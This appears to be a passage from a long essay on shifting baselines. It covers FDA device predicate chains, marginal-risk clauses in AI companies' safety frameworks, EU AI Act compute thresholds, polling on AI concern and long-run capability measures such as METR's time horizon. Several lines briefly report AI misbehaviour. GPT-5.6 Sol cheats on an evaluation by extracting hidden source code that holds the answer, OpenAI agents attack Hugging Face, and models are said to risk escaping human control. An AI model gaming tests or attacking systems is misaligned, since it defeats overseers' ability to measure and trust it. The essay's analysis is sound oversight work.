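Demanding a full trial for every change to every device would be a mistake. Trials are slow and expensive, patients wait for improvements in the meantime, and most changes are too small for a trial to assess. In the invented chain, the first step raised the five-year rate from 3 percent to 3.15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need more than 200,000 patients in each of two groups.

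Detecting the difference between 3 percent and 13 percent, however, would take only about 110 patients in each group. A trial too small to detect the effect of one step can therefore detect the combined effect of thirty, provided that it compares the newest device with an early one that worked well. Regulators could approve most small changes by comparison with the previous device and still periodically require a trial against a fixed reference device.

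Even the critics didn't want trials for every device. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, the hip study's senior author, called for randomised trials of high-risk devices. She added that premarket approval, the stricter route, doesn't always involve a randomised trial either.

### Medical AI on the same route

The FDA has cleared nearly all medical AI devices through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, of which 668 (96.7 percent) took that route. Randomised trials were reported for six of the 691.

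The 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared by comparison in 2024 had 141 different main predicates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those predicates, 137 had also entered through 510(k), so most chains were at least two comparisons long. Fifty of the predicates didn't use AI, which means the FDA had judged an AI product substantially equivalent to something that worked without it.

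These numbers don't show that medical AI is getting worse. All 691 devices in the earlier study were class II, and most were for radiology, where a company can test software cheaply on stored scans. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that applications can also include clinical and laboratory testing, so a device cleared by comparison may still have evidence behind it. But *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI software that assesses plaque in heart arteries, points out that clearance doesn't certify that a device has a clinical benefit or that two current products give comparable results.

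### Marginal risk

Companies that build general-purpose AI make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, as opposed to absolute risk, which is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally a sensible measure, partly because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related case for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. The right answers needed to judge either one are often unavailable because outcomes arrive late or can't be known, and people may simply have assumed that the old process was safe.

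Much depends on the choice of baseline. In another invented example, the chance of a certain kind of disaster is 1 percent a year before any AI model can contribute to it, and developers are allowed to release a model if it adds less than half a percentage point.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to what was already available | Added to the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
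| Model B | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points (over the limit) |
| Model C | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points (over the limit) |

If developers compare each model with what is already available, all three pass and the risk more than doubles, but if they use the world before AI as the baseline, they stop after the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this result and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

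The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep". The forum, whose members include the six companies below, also gives two reasons against a baseline fixed in, say, 2023. A company that kept to it could fall behind less careful rivals, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum left the question open, but it expected companies to update their thresholds as society's tolerance for risk changes. Such updates would make safety rules depend directly on how much risk the public has grown used to.

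Williams and colleagues and the forum describe what each company's framework allowed in 2025:

| Company | Comparison with what others have released |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, but it could lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could lower safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones |
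| Google DeepMind | Could lower security if other public models had similar abilities and weaker security |
| Meta | Asked whether a catastrophe would be impossible without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Measured what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | Measured what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

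If we read Meta's test literally, it oddly implies that neither of two models is critical once each can help someone carry out the same attack, because the attack no longer depends on either one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### Copying the least careful rival

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

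The last condition prevents two companies that both follow it from lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, because the one with weaker safeguards may not lower them further. Safeguards stop declining just above the level of the least careful company that doesn't follow the rule. If that company keeps cutting its safeguards, everyone else may follow.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably, because companies struggle to evaluate their own models and know less about a rival's hidden safeguards. The overall risk could also rise in ways the comparison doesn't measure. An attacker may not know about the rival's weaker model, or may combine two models with different strengths. More people will encounter a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice if two companies offer one. And if each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control,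 releasing both roughly doubles the chance that at least one does. Each decision can look justified by itself while the total risk grows unnoticed, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

They contrast this with European transport, where a common rule requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule also uses a moving baseline, but it permits no increase in risk, so small steps can make things worse only through measurement errors. Marginal risk is a more dangerous standard because companies may treat a small increase as acceptable each time.

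*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects marginal risk as a basis for policy. It argues that the concept makes an unacceptable total seem normal, and that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should still be a tenth to a third of the total. A reader's reply disputes that ratio, which is indeed wrong when each developer's risk is large. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2 percent. Without one of them it would still be 96 percent, so that developer could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. A test of marginal risk can therefore be most lenient when the total risk is highest.

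### When a changed model counts as new in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed number where possible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model, so a developer can't restart the compute count by calling each update minor. A company that trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 0.3 × 10²⁵ has passed the 10²⁵ threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also keep assessing a systemic-risk model for as long as the model is in use.

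A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its *General FAQ* describes this threshold as high and as sparing the vast majority of developers who build on existing models.

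The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the computation that went into the version it received. None exceeds the one-third limit, but the last version has taken 2.9 times as much computation as the first model. If the Commission measured each change against the first model, the second company would exceed the limit, because its modification used 39 percent as much computation as that model. The guidelines refer to "the original model", which in a chain of modifications could be either the first model or the version each company received.

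For now this gap is mostly theoretical, because the Commission thinks that few modifications come near the one-third threshold. The criterion is also only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a dangerous change as significant even if it used little compute. The Commission says it may revise the approach as companies use more compute for modifications.

The Act's central definition does have a moving baseline. Apart from the presumption about computation, the Act defines the models of concern as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission states that this is not a fixed level. A developer that passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that its model is still well behind the leaders. Abilities that would have put a model among the most advanced in 2025 might not do so in 2028, even if they are just as dangerous. This approach is defensible, since the law reserves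 its heaviest duties for new and poorly understood models. But it means that no one can tell from the category whether the ordinary model has become more dangerous.

None of these calculations directly measures autonomy. When Anthropic made automated checking the default in Claude Code, agents began to work much longer between interruptions. Changing a default takes no training computation, so the thresholds can't cover such a change, although the developer's duty of continuous risk assessment could.

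### Known exceptions and unread chains

In the history of the hip implants, officials noticed that a rule had slipped. Class III devices were supposed to use the 510(k) route only temporarily. In 1990 Congress noticed that they were still using it, and told the FDA to draw up a schedule for ending the exception. By December 2012 the exception had lasted 36 years, even though everyone who needed to know about it could. The FDA had still not finished ending it, and 19 types of high-risk device could reach patients without premarket approval.

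Officials also knew that a faulty device could serve as a predicate. RAPS reports that Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, called on Congress to close that loophole. He said the law obliged his staff to clear a device with an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered the older device off the market. A voluntary recall wasn't enough to disqualify it. This looks much more like the trap in which people see a problem but can't act on it alone than like a shifted baseline.

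Patients and doctors may have been less aware. Redberg told UCSF that many of them didn't know how many devices lacked clinical data, though this was her impression and not a survey result. Probably nobody had looked at the whole ancestry of the ASR XL until three researchers assembled the documents. People can know that a rule is weak in general and still miss its effect in a particular case, because each reviewer reads only one application.

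Officials have mostly made their recent decisions on AI openly, and many of those decisions add duties. Before August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had no obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission consulted the public for a month before it issued its guidelines. It explained its reasons for each threshold and noted in a footnote that it had changed one after the consultation. The Act allowed the Commission to impose fines from 2 August 2026, and gave developers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. California has also passed a transparency law for the most advanced AI. This growth in rules is the opposite of what we would expect if officials had come to regard unregulated AI as normal.

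But more rules don't guarantee a stable standard, because governments may adopt the companies' baselines along with their expertise. Williams and colleagues find that the EU's code of practice seems to let companies judge security against models that anyone can download, and leaves unclear whether they may judge safety against a competitor's model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it meets the California law and the EU code. It said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and the new document applied the relevant parts. If those parts include the marginal-risk clause, regulators could end up judging a company partly by a baseline it chose for itself, without any official having decided to lower a standard.

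## Surveys: whether alarm about AI has faded

Voters can push back against officials whose standards have slipped, but only if the voters are still alarmed about AI. Pollsters can check whether they are by asking the same question year after year. But long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, because most surveys cover a single point in time.

### Concerned or excited

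The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the longest series here. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists all six waves.

| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
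| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, but the answers barely changed when it adopted the current wording a year later. Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the following summer, just after ChatGPT appeared. Concern then stayed level for three years. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ended on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

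The total has stayed flat, but concern has grown among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 39 percent in 2024, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It reached 47 percent in 2025, according to Tynes's *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* (2026), and 55 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years.

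Concern among people under 30 has risen 16 points since 2024. If they make up about a fifth of adults, that should have raised the total by about 3 points. The total rose by only 1, so concern among adults 30 and over probably fell by nearly 3 points. That drop is small enough to be sampling error, but it is the only hint of fading in this series.

### Extinction, speed and control

The polling firm YouGov has repeated a more drastic question: how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first put it to a very large sample in April 2023.

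| Date | Americans asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Here alarm did fade for a while. YouGov (2023) found only a slight dip by November of the first year, but a year later the figure was down to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. It was still 37 percent in March 2025, then rebounded in June (YouGov, 2025). By April 2026 it was almost back to the starting point (YouGov, 2026). Both the fall and the recovery are too large to be sampling error alone.

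Some of the change in the results may come from differences between the questionnaires. According to YouGov, the extinction question was the last of three in April 2023, while in 2026 it was the thirtieth, after questions on deepfakes, lost jobs and surveillance. Still, people who had stopped worrying by late 2024 must have been able to worry again, because within a year or so about as many people were worried as before.

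After the July incidents, the answers split by politics. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared the new results with those of 2023. Concern rose from 42 percent to 61 percent among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI development, so a shared process of getting used to AI doesn't explain the difference. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down might explain part of it.

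Other polls taken after July covered the speed of AI development and control over AI. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted development slowed but not stopped. In October, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent called AI's development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

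That 64 percent isn't comparable with the 72 percent of 1,001 American voters who wanted to slow AI down in August 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The earlier poll covered only voters, and a person can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it, so the apparent 8-point fall isn't evidence for or against habituation. Fox News does have comparable figures over time for worry in general. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier.

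Outside the United States, the polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey in about 30 countries, asking people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives averages of 53 percent nervous and 52 percent excited for 2025. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, follows the series from 2022 and puts the nervous share at 52 percent, which it describes as an increase. Ipsos also found that excitement seems tied to people's economic outlook, so the averages could move for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

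British opinion has changed suddenly at least once. YouGov had tracked what Britons see as the top threats to human survival for six years when the share naming AI jumped by 10 points, according to its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

### Why a flat line proves little

The obvious test of whether people in general have got used to AI is whether their concern has fallen. If it has risen, that is evidence that they haven't. Flat concern is harder to interpret, because respondents judge AI as it is in the year of the survey, and AI systems did far more in 2026 than in 2023.

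The adaptive-baseline model predicts such a flat line. If the thing that makes a person uneasy grows steadily and her baseline keeps adjusting, she ends up equally uneasy every year.

In three imaginary towns, AI agents work for one hour between human checks in year 1 and for 64 hours in year 4. Pollsters ask whether people are concerned about AI agents. They also describe the year 1 agent, with its one-hour limit and original error rate, and ask whether using it would be unacceptable.

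| What happens in the town | Concerned about AI agents, year 1 → year 4 | Object to the year-1 agent, year 1 → year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People keep their standards, and agents get no safer | 50% → 90% | 50% → 50% |
| People keep their standards, and agents get much safer | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| People's standards slip, and agents get no safer | 50% → 50% | 50% → 10% |

The usual question gives the same flat 50 percent whether the agents have become safer or people's standards have slipped. Only the question about the year-1 agent distinguishes warranted trust from a shifted baseline. Standards can slip even when concern rises. Suppose agents got no safer and concern rose from 50 to 60 percent, but would have risen to 90 percent had standards stayed the same. The slip in standards would then have offset 30 of the 40 points by which concern would otherwise have risen.

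The wording of actual survey questions adds to the problem. Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI, which encourages people to judge the latest change rather than how much AI is used overall. Asking whether AI is developing too fast has the same effect, since someone can be content with this year's pace without considering how far AI has already come. Pew's answer options also don't record how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would choose the same answer both times.

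Many respondents may not be thinking of AI agents. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 26 percent of Americans said they never used AI tools, and another 17 percent said they used them less than once a month. These people could give the same answer every year because their idea of AI hasn't changed since they first read about chatbots.

### A survey with a fixed description

To find out whether standards have moved, a pollster would have to describe one system in detail and never update the description. It might read:

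*An AI system reads and sends a company's email, changes its files and spends up to $500 of its money. It works for eight hours before anyone checks. About one job in 200 contains a serious mistake.*

Every year, respondents would say whether it is acceptable for a company to use this system. Stating the error rate matters because respondents would otherwise assume whatever reliability they had come to expect. A separate group could rate a description of that year's typical system, which would show how far ratings of the two systems had diverged.

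Some of the respondents should be the same people each year, so that the pollster could ask them what they answered in the first year. If a man now accepts the system and wrongly believes that he always did, that is personal amnesia, and his first-year answers are the independent record that Papworth's test requires. If he remembers objecting and can explain why he changed his mind, he hasn't forgotten his earlier view. He may have learned, for instance, that most of the mistakes are easy to reverse.

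To detect generational amnesia, the survey would need to record age, experience with AI agents and years in the job separately, since a fifty-year-old who changed careers last month is new to the job. In any single year, people with few years in the job are also the people who started recently, so the results couldn't show whether inexperience or a recent starting point made them more accepting. It would help to compare people with two years in the job in 2027 with people who have two years in the job in 2030.

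The pollster would also have to compare each wave with more than just the previous one. Two surveys the size of Pew's can reliably detect only changes of about 2.5 points or more. If acceptance rose by 2 points a year, the pollster could honestly report no significant change every year, even though acceptance would have risen by 10 points after five years.

### The nearest existing studies

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether alarm has faded, because it repeats a 2022 question on whether using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments will lead to better or worse health for patients. In June 2026, 37 percent said better, 36 percent said worse and 26 percent expected little difference. Overall, opinion had hardly changed since 2022.

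The share of people under 30 who expected worse health rose from 29 to 45 percent, while the share of people aged 65 and over who expected better health rose by 8 points to 42 percent. Generational amnesia would be expected to produce the reverse pattern, because the oldest people remember medicine without AI the longest and the youngest should find AI in medicine normal.

The members of the "under 30" group also change over time. In Pew's longer series, people who were 25 to 29 in 2021 had left the group by 2026 and people who had been 13 to 17 had joined it, so roughly two-fifths of the group was new. Its concern still rose, so growing up with AI evidently didn't make this generation relaxed about it. Many of them seem to be thinking about work. Pew found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

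The wording of the healthcare question stayed the same, but "AI for diagnoses" meant a different product in 2026 than in 2022. Older people may have become more hopeful because the tools improved. The question is also about what people expect to happen, and someone can expect good results from a system and still object to its making the decision.

YouGov's questions about trust relate more directly to autonomy. In June 2025, 67 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and in April 2026 the figure was 64 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The share who distrusted AI to provide accurate information rose from 43 percent in March 2025 to 50 percent that June, then fell to 45 percent. Over those 13 months, at least, people didn't become much more willing to hand decisions to AI.

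People who use AI at least weekly are much more optimistic about its effect on society than other people. In June 2025, about a third of Americans used AI tools that often. Of these users, 51 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27 percent a negative one. Subtracting them from the national totals implies that about 14 percent of everyone else expected a positive effect and 56 percent a negative one.

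That gap could mean that using AI makes people complacent, or that people who like AI use it more. Young adults use AI more than older adults do, yet their concern has grown the most. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to calm people either. In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI worried that it might end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

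### The AI effect and "table stakes"

AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence. They call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and the writer Pamela McCorduck described the effect in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979).

Chess is the usual example of people changing the test for machine intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence had a good reason, because they had learned that a machine could play it without general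 intelligence. They hadn't necessarily forgotten how impressive it once seemed.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed more broadly that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect. For example, he wrote that people quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a novel. This plausibly describes OpenAI's keenest customers, but he cites no survey to support it.

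Many Americans seem to assume that AI will stay roughly as good as it is today. In April 2026, 34 percent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37 percent thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 47 percent now and 45 percent in ten years, and for diagnosing illness, 22 and 31 percent. People who always expected the next breakthrough would surely have predicted more progress.

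Getting used to what a machine can do is also different from letting it act unchecked. Online translators have been familiar for about twenty years, and people rate AI more highly at translation than at any other skill on YouGov's list, so if familiarity led people to give up oversight, it should have done so for translation. Yet when Yam and colleagues asked about translating for patients, 52 percent of Americans were open to AI only if a human did a final review, and 26 percent would let it work alone. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5 percent would accept AI without review.

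This comparison shows that an ability can become routine without most people wanting to remove the human check. People may treat an AI translator differently where the stakes are lower than in a hospital, such as on a holiday.

Altman's "table stakes" could still apply to autonomy in time. Once buyers expect an agent to work all afternoon without interrupting them, a more cautious agent will seem defective. They might remember that agents used to ask before acting, but they would no longer accept one that did.

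### What people say and what they allow

Use of AI has grown alongside worry about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024 and that about one in four adults used chatbots daily. It also found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the Fox News poll, the share of voters who used AI at least monthly rose 6 points in six months, to 48 percent.

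People can worry about AI's effect on society and still ask a chatbot for a recipe without contradicting themselves, so a pollster can't infer from their concern how closely they supervise the AI they use. In April 2026, 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. Some of them may well behave like the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands their coding agent showed them.

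Many people also can't act on their concern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the October poll, expects self-driving trucks to run on his motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Respondents to the CBS News poll wanted AI to slow down but also the United States to develop it faster than China, much like the firms that would give up an advantage only if their rivals did too. A government that saw high concern and rising use could wrongly conclude that the concern wasn't serious.

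Pollsters could learn more by asking people what they allow AI to do as well as how they feel about it. Panel members could agree to share the permission settings on their AI tools once a year, and researchers could compare those settings with the same people's answers about what an AI system should be allowed to do on its own.

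## Long-run measurements and fixed reference points

A written record doesn't fade as memory does. If people keep one and consult it, that casts doubt on premise 3 of the argument about AI, that people forget the older state or stop using it, and on premise 4, that no fixed measure restores it. There is a widely read record of what AI systems can do, but the record of how much people let them do is much thinner.

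### METR's time horizon

The best-known record is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from 2025, introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

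P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and k at 1, a model completes half of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, which is probably more useful than the 50 percent horizon for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

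The horizon is not how long the model itself works. It might take five minutes over a job that takes a person an hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates using a larger set of tasks. The last two rows below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
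|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "At least" 16 hours | None usable |

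The first four values predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent. A full 20 percent reduction would bring Claude Opus 4.5 down to a little over four hours. The 12-hour figure was still on METR's page in April, after the correction.

In the January data, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold), and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). Even at the slowest of these rates, the difference between 2023 and 2026 would be obvious to anyone who looked at the table.

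### Above sixteen hours

METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks in that set. It needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to place the model on the curve, and by 2026 the best models failed very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

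In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

METR published a further update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker on work that required judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered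 none of the tests useful.

Uncertainty about the highest measurements matters less for judging whether baselines have shifted than for forecasting. Nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.6 belongs at 5 hours or 66, but either figure is far above GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

### How a record gets lost

Most AI tests have a much shorter useful life. *When AI builds itself* describes one in which a system receives the materials behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the test, which means they scored too high for it to separate better systems from worse ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

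Researchers then write a harder test, and the scores start again near the bottom. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can draw a long trend line through scores from different tests, because they aren't comparable. A model that gets 98 percent on the old test and 12 percent on the new one hasn't become worse, but someone who sees only the new chart will take 12 percent as the starting point.

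METR used human working time as the common scale, so that it could put tasks lasting from a few seconds to eight hours on one chart. That helps a great deal, though the chart still depends on which tasks METR picks. When METR switched from its old task set to the January one, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Neither model had changed, but the measured growth between them went from about 54-fold to about 91-fold.

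METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier set, because some were no longer publicly available and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A company could keep a working copy of a model it has withdrawn and let testers run it again, whereas a fisheries biologist can't go back and count the groupers of 1950. If the company doesn't keep a copy, part of the baseline is permanently lost.

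Later accounts can also get the history wrong. Newsroom America reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave seven months, and the faster rate came later.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely words. Using the same text every year would avoid switching to harder tests, provided the text stayed out of the training data. But a fall from 10 to 9 would give an ordinary reader very little idea of what had changed.

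### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tries to rescue the old scores by joining many tests on a single scale. Its Capabilities Index borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability C, every test gets a difficulty D and a slope s, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores:

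Expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−s × (C − D))]

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.2, and three models.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy test (D = 120) | Score on the hard test (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 135 | 95% | 5% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% |

The two better models score less than 5 points apart on the easy test, as do the two weaker models on the hard test. The middle model has a measurable score on both tests, so it links them, and the three models are equally spaced on the scale.

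This method works only if one number is enough to describe a model. A system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at judgement gets a score somewhere in between that depends on the mix of tests. The method also treats a test as equally hard for every model, which is wrong if later models have seen the questions in training. And because it fits all the models and tests together, adding new tests can slightly change the scores of old models.

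Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. For example, if a test measures whether models can make scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few would matter more than any later improvement. He thinks no existing measure of AI capability has a proper unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of warming.

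If he is right, the index can still correct a shifted baseline, because the order of the models is enough to show that capability has changed. But it can't support a rule such as "review the system when capability has risen by 25 percent". That kind of rule needs something countable, such as hours between human checks or dollars spent without approval.

### Measuring the work that people hand over

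A long time horizon also doesn't mean that agents do long jobs unsupervised, or even that they could do them outside a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the test results with figures on real work inside AI companies. Agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for vague instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed.

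OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied widely by task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing some kinds of code. These figures measure whether agents could finish the work, and someone may still have been checking it.

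A scale of autonomy levels comes closer to measuring what people have handed over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes one imaginary agent at each of five levels, with the same model, tools and request throughout. At the second level, the user is a collaborator and can take over the agent's work whenever she likes. At the third, she is a consultant who can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.

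Those definitions depend on what the user can do, so they don't change as the technology improves. If an email assistant moves from the second level to the third, its users have lost something by the standard of 2025, whatever they expect by then. The essay proposes that an independent body certify each agent's level. But a certificate would leave out some things that matter, such as how much damage the agent could do. It would also be the same for an approver who reads each request as for the testers who approved nearly all of the dangerous commands.

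In September 2026, Anthropic published a striking series on autonomy itself, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic has therefore recorded its own starting point, contrary to the assumption in premise 4 that nobody will.

But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the model used in August gave higher ratings to the same work than the one used in February, part of the rise could be an artefact. Humans could check this by rating a sample of tasks from both months without knowing the dates. Claude's share can also rise without people leading fewer projects than before. Suppose that people led 100 projects in both months, and that in August Claude also led 35 new ones that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share would then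 be 26 percent.

### Ten steps of 5 percent

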